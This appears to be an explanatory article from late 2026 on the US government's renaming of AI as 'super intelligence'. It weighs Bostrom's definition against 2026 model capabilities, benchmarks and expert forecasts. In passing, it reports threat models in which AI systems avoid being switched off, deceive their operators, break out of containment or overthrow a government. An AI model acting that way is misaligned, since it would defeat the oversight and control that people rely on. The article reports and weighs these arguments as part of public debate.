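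The grid does not specify which tasks a general system must master, or what share of them, and it includes no benchmark for measuring this. The paper presenting it calls the placement of examples approximate, and some placements are debatable. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, appears one level below superhuman. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the grid classifies systems only as narrow or general. A system that could do everything a hospital's doctors do, but nothing outside medicine, would have no obvious place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

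Morris and colleagues also set a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did. They require it to outperform every human but do not mention a margin, so a system slightly better than the best person at nearly everything would count. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the grid, instead require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. In their example, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They restrict the specialists to 2010 technology because otherwise the specialists could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

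These definitions differ on how far a system must exceed human ability. A system that equaled the best human expert in every field would arguably be superintelligent in some sense, since no individual has ever had that range. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between their AGI and their superintelligence. But all the definitions measure ability against that of humans and require breadth. They explicitly exclude systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which are superhuman in a single domain.

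### Why the word carries a warning

Many people who use the word "superintelligence" use it to name a danger. Bostrom has written that, faced with an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". Bostrom (2009) points out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, that humans dominate the planet because of their brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. If intelligence put people in charge, a more intelligent being might take their place. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes compares people with gorillas, which are also primates but are close to extinction while humans run the world.

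The comparison with gorillas shows that a gap in intelligence can be dangerous to the weaker side, but not that a machine would want to do harm. The fuller argument relies on the point that intelligence and goals are separate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has suggested that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. A superintelligence would then come into conflict with people without any ill will, and would be better at winning. Critics doubt several of these steps, especially the assumption that a system built by people and trained on human writing would pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

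Morris and colleagues think that most risks at levels below "Expert AGI" come from what people do with the technology. They associate human extinction and comparable disasters mainly with the top two general levels of their grid, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also mention the military risk that the first country to achieve superintelligence might gain a substantial advantage over the others, which could destabilize international relations.

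Campaigners adopted the word in the same sense. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

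This is very nearly Bostrom's definition, with "significantly" in place of "greatly" and "essentially all" in place of "virtually all". The statement also praises "innovative AI tools" and contrasts them with superintelligence, so its signatories could support the ban while using AI every day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people later signed. The definition is clear enough for a petition, but a law would need a test for whether a system is superintelligent, which the statement does not provide.

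Some people use the word optimistically. I. J. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine, and many technologists expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. Genewein and colleagues caution against excessive hopes and fears, because a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and would still be bound by the laws of physics and the limits of computation. But optimists and pessimists alike have used the word for something with enormous consequences, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone choosing a name.

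### How companies used the word before September 2026

AI companies had been stretching the term for more than a year before Trump adopted it. At first they used it in a sense close to Bostrom's. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves. It said it was using "superintelligence" rather than "AGI" to stress a much higher level of ability.

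Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead that team as OpenAI's chief scientist, left and co-founded **Safe Superintelligence** in June 2024. The company said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing else first. It did not publish a definition, but its plan only makes sense if the word refers to something that does not exist yet. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he pictured a system like a very gifted teenager, which could learn to do any job and would become expert after its release. Such a system would count as a superintelligence in Sutskever's sense because of what it could learn to do, but it would not yet meet Bostrom's definition.

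**Meta** applied the word to a consumer product. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work into a new organization called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would know its users well and help them with their own goals, probably through smart glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with the aim of centrally automating all valuable work. On a call with investors the same day, he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

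That definition is at least as strict as Bostrom's, but the product described in the letter is much more modest. A good chatbot with a camera and a long memory might be enough to help people be better friends and make things they enjoy. "Personal" also changes the associations of "superintelligence". It suggests something that belongs to the user, like a personal computer, whereas Bostrom and the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* had worried about something that nobody could own or control.

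**Microsoft** went furthest from the established sense. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within set limits and tends to specialize in particular domains. The example closest to completion was "medical superintelligence". In June 2025 Microsoft had reported that an experimental system correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 percent for a group of practicing physicians. The physicians could not consult colleagues or reference books, as they normally would, so the comparison favored the system.

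Even a perfect score would not have made it a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because its skill is confined to one field. On the "Levels of AGI" grid it would be high-level narrow AI, in the same column as Stockfish. Suleyman limited the domains for safety, because a system that is brilliant at medicine and has little independence is much easier to control than one that is brilliant at everything. The policy may well be sensible, but it removes the breadth that had distinguished superintelligence from a very good specialized tool.

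In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", which suggests he thought readers may have seen the word used more loosely.

Pearl writes that until September 2026 nobody doing serious work in AI would have said that AI and superintelligence were the same thing, "or even close". The claim that nobody treated them as the same holds up well, since Microsoft and Meta changed what would count as superintelligence but still used the word for systems they hoped to build. The "or even close" is less secure, because Meta's new organization included the teams behind its existing models and products. Thousands of people were therefore already doing ordinary AI work under the name "Superintelligence" more than a year before the Pentagon's office did. Meta had named those teams after a goal, though,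 while the September order gave the name to the software itself.

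## Does anything the office runs, or any AI of late 2026, fit that meaning?

Every AI program that the Super Intelligence Office runs counts as "super intelligence" under the September order, but none is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. On the public evidence, no other AI system of December 2026 is one either. Showing this for the best commercial models takes much more argument than it did a year earlier, because they now beat nearly everyone at some very hard tasks.

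### Three systems under two definitions

A spam filter is one of the simplest programs that people call AI. A basic one counts words. Suppose half of all incoming mail is junk, and the word "lottery" appears in 2 percent of junk messages but only 0.01 percent of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 messages of each kind, 200 junk messages and one ordinary message contain the word. A new message with "lottery" in it therefore has a 200 in 201 chance (99.5 percent) of being junk, so the filter moves it to the junk folder.

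Such a filter meets the statutory definition of AI. People set its objective, keeping junk out of the inbox, and it makes predictions and acts on them in a virtual environment, the inbox. Its input comes from machines (the messages) and from people (who mark some of them as junk), and the word counts are its model. The statute does have a lower limit, though a very low one. A filter that only blocked a typed-in list of addresses would be a harder case, because it would not build a model of anything.

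The filter meets almost no part of Bostrom's definition. It sorts mail far faster than a person could, but most people would judge any single message at least as well, and it can do nothing else. Few people would call a table of word counts an "intellect".

Maven Smart System meets the statutory definition of AI in more than one way. Its vision models make predictions, and its ranked lists of weapons are recommendations. The officer makes the decision to strike, but the statute lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as alternatives. Some parts of Maven, such as the map, would probably not count as AI on their own.

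Maven also has a better claim than the filter to "greatly exceed" human performance. In the Army exercises, about 20 people using it matched a cell of more than 2,000. But that compares people with the software to people without it, and analysts still check its labels. Nearly all of Maven's work is also in one field, planning and running military operations. Only the language models inside it could discuss a tax return or a poem, and that breadth comes from the companies that built them. Whether anything the office runs is superintelligent therefore depends on whether the commercial models are.

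OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of the strongest of these. It easily meets the statutory definition because a user sets the objective in a request, and the model responds with predictions and recommendations or, when it has tools, runs programs and navigates websites on its own. Unlike the other two, it can attempt almost any intellectual task that fits into text or pictures.

| | Spam filter | Maven Smart System | GPT-6 Astra |
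|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition of AI | Met | Met | Met |
| Bostrom: an "intellect" | Hardly | Doubtful, since it is many programs working with their users | Arguably |
| Bostrom: "greatly exceeds" humans | In speed only | In speed and volume, with people checking | In some fields |
| Bostrom: "virtually all domains" | One task | One line of work | Attempts nearly all, excels in some |

Only the last column leaves much to argue about.

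### Is superintelligence still hypothetical?

Vincent wrote in DefenseScoop on 24 November 2026 that the renaming marked no new technological milestone, and that the established term typically means "hypothetical future systems". Five days earlier, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. These statements are compatible, since a system that may arrive in 2027 does not exist yet. But reporters have called superintelligence hypothetical for so long that the description is worth checking again.

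In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that skeptics used to name the events that would make them worry, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects to the "neverending shell game" in which people respond by choosing a new event. One way to avoid this when judging whether an AI is superintelligent is to keep to a standard written long before the results came in, such as Bostrom's from 2014.

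### What AI did in 2026

The biggest change was in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but two years later were good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether, under the equations for the motion of fluids, a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The proof, which Patel says took the AI 88 hours, shows that such a flow can break down in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

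On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a formula gives the approximate number up to any larger limit. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what amounts to a very tight bound on the error in such an estimate.

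Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it has 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. Nobody yet has a version that a person could read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

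According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That makes the proof a joint result, and weaker evidence for a superhuman machine than a proof by Claude alone would be. Other results that year involved much less human skill. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which the person prompting the AI had no formal expertise in mathematics.

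For their own study, they collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the task is to find the size of the main disturbances that first develop at a certain height above it. This requires setting up the flow on a computer, solving the equations and measuring the result. The researchers turned formulas into hard-to-guess numbers so that a program could grade the answers. They kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a fair sample of the field.

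With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average of about $2.33 each. Without the web it solved 46. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both ways, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, two models with freely downloadable weights, solved between 21 and 27. Each model had only one run, so a repeat might change these scores a little. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked them and found the mistakes in their own solutions. No other model solved the one problem Astra missed, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it.

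Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculation, and that they cover more of physics than any one person. This partly supports the "greatly exceeds" part of the definition. A test with an answer key written by experts can readily show that a machine equals them, but it can't easily show how far ahead the machine is. The corrected solutions suggest that the models are somewhat ahead, and the range of subjects they cover suggests a larger lead.

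But before physicists can calculate anything, somebody has to build a theory, find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. In their experience, current agents have poor "taste" in problems and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when the first proves too hard. They don't think anyone can hand an agent a major physics problem and expect a solution. They admit that they have no measurements to support these views, and that other physicists may have had better results.

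The results of a second physics test were less impressive. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 106 problems and marked their answers part by part. The models completely solved 49 to 68 percent of the problems that required deriving a published result. On problems that required working out what would follow if a theory's conditions changed, the range was 19 to 74 percent without tools. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two tests used different problems and marking, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a program that checks only a final number cannot detect a gap in the reasoning behind it.

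The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about mathematics. Patel quotes him as saying that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things. That is a good reason to take the systems seriously, but it doesn't help them meet Bostrom's definition. The 1998 version includes scientific creativity, and choosing what to work on is a large part of that.

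### Where the same models fail

*Humanity's First Exam* is a test of easy questions. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, began with mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds. They then wrote new questions, each testing a single skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that ordinary people could do it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. Each remaining question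 has three close variants, which may change the wording or the objects. The exam therefore has 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

The researchers then scored 18 models. The five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model in the physics test, scored highest for consistency, with 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

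The drop is mostly what one would expect from small error rates adding up. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row about 5 percent of the time. An accuracy that is excellent for someone checking a single answer is therefore far too low for an agent that has to take a hundred steps without a mistake.

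There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the exam makes AI look worse than a random set of easy questions would. They also describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which doesn't rule out human mistakes such as miscounting mugs.

Misreading pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Other tests from November 2026 found the same weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, showed consistent failures in current models. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The most common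 cause was misjudging depth in a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene. In another case, a model straightening a crooked photo checked the result, judged it level and submitted it when it was still three degrees off.

These tests used general-purpose models, so they don't measure the specialized vision software that draws Maven's boxes. But they are still relevant to the claim that a system exceeds people in "virtually all domains", because visual perception is a very large domain.

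Some gaps between people and AI models have closed quickly. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning questions with some tricks in them, used to advertise that ordinary people beat the best models, but they have since crossed out that claim on their website. Claude Fable had come within two points of the human score of 83.7 percent, which was based on only nine people. Conclusions drawn from the 2025 version of such a test would now be wrong.

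Current AI has more serious weaknesses in long, open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a checkable answer and tasks without one. When they had leading agents carry out AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Patel (2026), who is much more optimistic, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it naive to look at GPT-6 and assume that it could automate all white-collar work.

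The phrase "virtually all" allows for exceptions, so miscounting a few mugs should not by itself disqualify a model that wrote a great proof. But the models also fall short at choosing research questions, learning on the job and running a long project without supervision, which together make up much of what skilled people do.

### Models that the companies have not released

A company can use a model internally before selling it, so the best AI may be more capable than the public models. Patel describes hundreds of recent mathematical results as "side quests" that promote upcoming models. These results add to the evidence of AI's ability in mathematics, where it was already very strong, but they don't show that it surpasses humans in nearly every field.

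There is also indirect evidence from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, which spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. That is a large effect, but a company with a superintelligence working on its research would presumably have sped up far more. An outsider can't rule out that some laboratory has one, though no public evidence suggests it.

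### How far off people think superintelligence is

Early in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November he expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. His argument is close to Good's. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then make many years' progress in one year.

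The success in mathematics persuaded him because he thinks AI research suits the machines even better. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which they can test directly. Persistence and a knack for combining ideas from different fields would help a lot with that. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues describe are evidence against his view, at least for current agents. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

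Two weeks later Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for that is 2040.

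Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software alone could drive an explosion. A company has a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data at any one time. If smarter AI could keep getting more out of that stock, each improvement would speed up the next, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would run for long. Kokotajlo expects that today's weaknesses, including the huge amounts of data that models need to learn, would "melt away" once AI did the research.

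Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This is Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his view, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

These forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Patel's forecast is about equaling the best expert in every field, which is less than "greatly exceeding" them, and a machine might be able to overthrow a government while still being bad at many things. The forecasters are a few people who think about explosive progress for a living, and they don't represent the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues give no date and expect society to change only as fast as people and organizations do, however good the models get. Even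 Kokotajlo and Christiano, who expect superintelligence soonest, describe it as still to come.

### The answer under each definition

The statutory definition of super intelligence covers the spam filter, Maven, GPT-6 Astra and almost everything else the office calls by that name. The definition sets no threshold of ability, so results in mathematics or physics don't affect whether a system qualifies.

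Nothing the office is known to run qualifies as superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. Maven is too narrow, and the commercial models are broad enough but are not far ahead of people in most of what they attempt. As far as the public record shows, the press is right that superintelligence does not yet exist. However, AI has passed human experts in some fields, so it would be wrong to say, as many writers did in 2025, that it is nowhere near them.

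A lower standard could give a different answer. The bill from Sanders and Casar would count a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a "broad range" of tasks. A lawyer could use the physics results to make a serious case that GPT-6 Astra already does, though the coffee mugs would be evidence against it.

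## What is the case for the new name, and how do critics answer it?

Trump disliked the word "artificial" more than a year before he told agencies to drop it. When he launched his administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said he couldn't stand the name and called the technology "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea from these remarks to the September order. Most of the arguments for the new name came after Trump's complaint about the old one.

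### Does "artificial" mean fake?

Trump told the UN that the word "artificial" makes intelligence fake, and that the technology is "actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). A week later he called it "a fake word" that made AI sound like a hoax. The next day he called it "a terrible word" (Pearl, 2026, *If You’re an AI Critic, Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Rebrand Is a Gift*). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos agreed in a Fox News interview that "artificial" is unflattering, saying that nobody wants an artificial sweetener.

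The argument depends on what "artificial" means. Trump and Bezos treat it as meaning "not real", as in an artificial flower. In *SIgh* (Siegler, 2026), a post on the site Spyglass, the technology writer M. G. Siegler says the old term made some sense because it meant man-made intelligence. Artificial light is artificial in this sense, since it is real light that comes from a lamp instead of the sun.

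John McCarthy's 1955 proposal mostly supports Siegler. McCarthy wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon to raise money for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". The word "simulate" leaves some room for Trump's reading, since a simulated storm produces no rain. But a simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and for many intellectual tasks a good enough simulation does the same job as the original. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that amounts to real intelligence, and changing the adjective doesn't settle the question.

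The linguist Emily Bender gives a less flattering account of how "artificial intelligence" got its name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article published months before the order, Bender (2026) calls the name "a marketing term" from its first use. By her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would unite a mixed set of research problems and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, the neighboring field associated with Norbert Wiener.

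This history helps Trump's case a little, because if the old name was also a sales pitch, he is not replacing a neutral scientific label. But Bender's main complaint is that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate text, match faces and write essays, as if a single invention did them all. "Super intelligence" covers the same software, so the complaint applies equally to the new name.

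Some critics think Trump removed the wrong word from the name. The writer David Litt argues that the shared language around AI already emphasizes intelligence too much and "artifice" too little (Litt, 2026, *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*). Pearl also finds "artificial" accurate and useful, and thinks "intelligence" is the problematic word.

### Is the technology already "super"?

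Trump has called "super" the "much more accurate" word since his UN speech. In the order, the White House argued that the technology's capabilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term first came into use, and that the new term better captures its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released the same day as the order, begins "Ushering in Super Intelligence".

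The first reason is historically doubtful. McCarthy and his three colleagues wrote about every feature of intelligence, and their research topics included "self-improvement" by machines. AI in 2026 can do far more than anything people could build in 1955, but it has not gone beyond what the four of them imagined.

The second reason is partly about the future, because promise and potential refer to what a system might do later. The "advancing capabilities" are real. The leading models now beat nearly everyone in mathematics and some kinds of physics, which is the best evidence for calling them "super", but the same name also covers a spam filter under the order.

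A defender could reply that "super" doesn't have to mean superhuman, since a supercomputer is just a computer that is much faster than most others. That is a fair point, but the prefix is useful there because it distinguishes the few fastest computers from the rest, while the order applies it to all AI systems. Siegler thinks "super" should indicate something beyond human intelligence, as people would expect from the word.

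On 4 December Trump himself came close to using the word in that older sense. Giella reports that he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". His warning makes sense for a very powerful machine, but not for most of the software his order covers.

### The name as a national goal

Trump said, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," when he presented America.gov, a new website for searching government information. He added that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Hendrix connects the new name to this wish to dominate, and points out that the AI Action Plan had already set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

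If the name states a goal, it doesn't need to be true yet. Meta had already named a group of research teams after something they hoped to build. Terrill reported in November that some experts have called the government's term more aspirational than accurate, but a supporter could accept that description and still defend the name.

However, the White House did not present the name as an aspiration. It used the order's title to announce an "era" and applied the name in the text to software that already exists. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so China already has super intelligence too, and there is nothing left to win. Trump's slogan makes more sense with the older meaning, under which nobody has built superintelligence yet.

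The AI race also predates the new name. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) reports that Trump began with "Whoever wins AI" at the UN and then corrected himself to "super intelligence". Trump has even claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, took to the new term. If Xi did adopt it, the name would no longer be much of a sign of American ambition in particular.

A national goal of building superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be far more controversial than a change of name. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that Trump has entered a dispute about where AI leads. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen and, with more reservations, Peter Thiel expect more powerful AI to end a long stagnation in science and the economy. The opposing side includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and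 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Blazakis is right that the word is part of this dispute, but the order does little to settle the dispute. It doesn't direct anyone to build a superintelligence, so the name is weak evidence that building one is now US policy.

### If words change anyway, why object?

One argument for the new name is that the meaning of "superintelligence" had already changed before Trump used it, so one more change does no great harm. The word once referred to something like God's will, and by 2025 Meta and Microsoft were using it loosely. Even Siegler, who dislikes the new use, concedes that "it's all just branding" in the end.

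Some critics question who gets to name a technology. The language specialist Tony Thorne asks whether technology labels should depend on "consensus or decree" (Thorne, 2026, *Intelligence(s) rebranded*). In the Irish Times column *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, Linehan (2026) argues that rebranding campaigns always come second to how people actually choose to speak. People could ignore Meta when it stretched the word, but federal employees can't ignore the president at work. A decree can therefore change official documents quickly and still fail to change how people speak elsewhere.

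Critics also reply that the older idea still needs its own word. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. Under the order's definition, superintelligence came decades ago, so Wang's warning would be meaningless. People could switch to "artificial superintelligence", the phrase in the bill from Sanders and Casar, but that brings back "artificial", the word Trump wants to retire. Siegler thinks people may well be saying "super intelligence" in 2030, but for systems beyond human level and not as a replacement for "AI".

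Thorne also put the question to two chatbots. ChatGPT's answer favored "AI" because the new term can make "a prediction about the future sound like a description of an existing reality". Gemini's answer mentioned that "SI" already stood for "synthetic intelligence" in some technical circles. It also grouped ChatGPT with AlphaFold as a narrow system, although the "Levels of AGI" grid puts them in different columns. Neither answer is expert testimony, and a differently worded question might have produced a different preference, but the sentence from ChatGPT is a good short statement of the objection.

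Other critics are less interested in keeping the older sense of the word. Sinha argues that the terms used for computer systems "actively distort" people's understanding of them, misdirect public concern and get in the way of good law. His criticism covers both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype, so it applies to Bostrom's "superintelligence" too. Siegler wants to keep the older sense, and the two agree only that Trump's use is bad.

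Writers on religion and entertainment have also criticized the name. In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, an essay for the Catholic magazine Crisis, Sammons (2026) calls Trump's habit of renaming things "usually relatively harmless" but thinks this new name could do wide-ranging harm. In The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), Alex Cranz sees the name as a distraction from the "very human problems" with AI.

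### What the public prefers

Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that political and technology leaders fear a public backlash against AI and data centers will slow the technology down, and that the new label is part of an effort to change how the public sees AI. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until mid-November, has begun calling data centers "super intelligence factories". If the purpose is better publicity, public opinion is a reasonable test of whether the name is working.

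The polling firm YouGov asked about the two terms in the week that Trump signed the order. It found that 53 percent of people thought "artificial intelligence" was the better name for the technology, while 9 percent preferred the new name. The other 38 percent presumably had no preference or weren't sure. Trump's own online polls don't offset this result, because they never offered the old name. But YouGov asked when the new name was only days old, and people often prefer a name they know, so asking again now would be more informative.

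In late November, the CNN analyst Harry Enten said that people in all 50 states had searched Google more for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" over the previous month, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). Searches are a rough measure, because they show what people want to look up, not which name they prefer. Some people who searched for "super intelligence" were probably looking for news about the renaming. That makes the result worse for Trump, because the new term trailed even with those searches included.

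Enten also cited a poll in which only 30 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and he doubted that a new name would help. Lawler's reason for doubt is that Trump wants to persuade people that AI is not a hoax, but polls suggest that most Americans already believe it is real and are worried about it for that reason.

### Which executives adopted the term

After the White House lunch on 29 September, Trump told reporters that the leading people in the field had "officially changed" the name. The accord they signed that day was not binding, and Pearl could not establish that they had agreed to the change. Some of them kept saying "AI" in front of Trump. Elon Musk corrected himself to "SI", and Huang, after slipping once, promised, "I am going to get good at this."

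Musk gave Trump a clearer endorsement on 4 October. He wrote on X that "super intelligence" was "better" and that he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his company SpaceX, "SpaceXSI". Trump posted a screenshot on Truth Social the same day without comment. *Trump Posts Not-So-Subtle Boast About ‘Super Intelligence’ Victory Over Elon Musk* (Pearl, 2026) counts Musk's endorsement as perhaps the president's biggest win so far. It was also the only full endorsement up to then from anyone who had attended the lunch, though more followed within days.

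| Executive | Response in September and October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Called the term "better" and planned to rename SpaceXAI |
| Jensen Huang, then at Nvidia | Used it repeatedly and defended it in a Bloomberg interview |
| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | Renamed a product from AIforce to SIforce |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Used it four times in a 500-word post that never mentioned "AI" |
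| Jeff Bezos, Project Prometheus | Said "I do like SI" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Kept his own one-word "superintelligence" in a post, then used the term on an earnings call |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the accord, with no clear position by 12 October |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Kept writing "AI", with no known public use of the new term by 12 October |

Zuckerberg is the hardest to classify, because he was using "superintelligence" more than a year before the order, and on an earnings call it sounds the same as "super intelligence." Altman did not attend the lunch, although OpenAI was one of the companies that signed the accord. Pearl notes that Altman could hardly adopt the new term fully without renaming OpenAI.

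Company representatives were more cautious in private than this list suggests, and they would not comment to Lawler on the record. Some said their companies generally supported the change and would use "SI" with the president and in federal work. Others did not expect the term to spread beyond those settings. One compared the new name to the "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives had adopted.

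### The term as a test of loyalty

In early October, Trump described "super intelligence" on Truth Social as "the highly accepted new and more accurate term" and called those who would not use it "THE ENEMY!"

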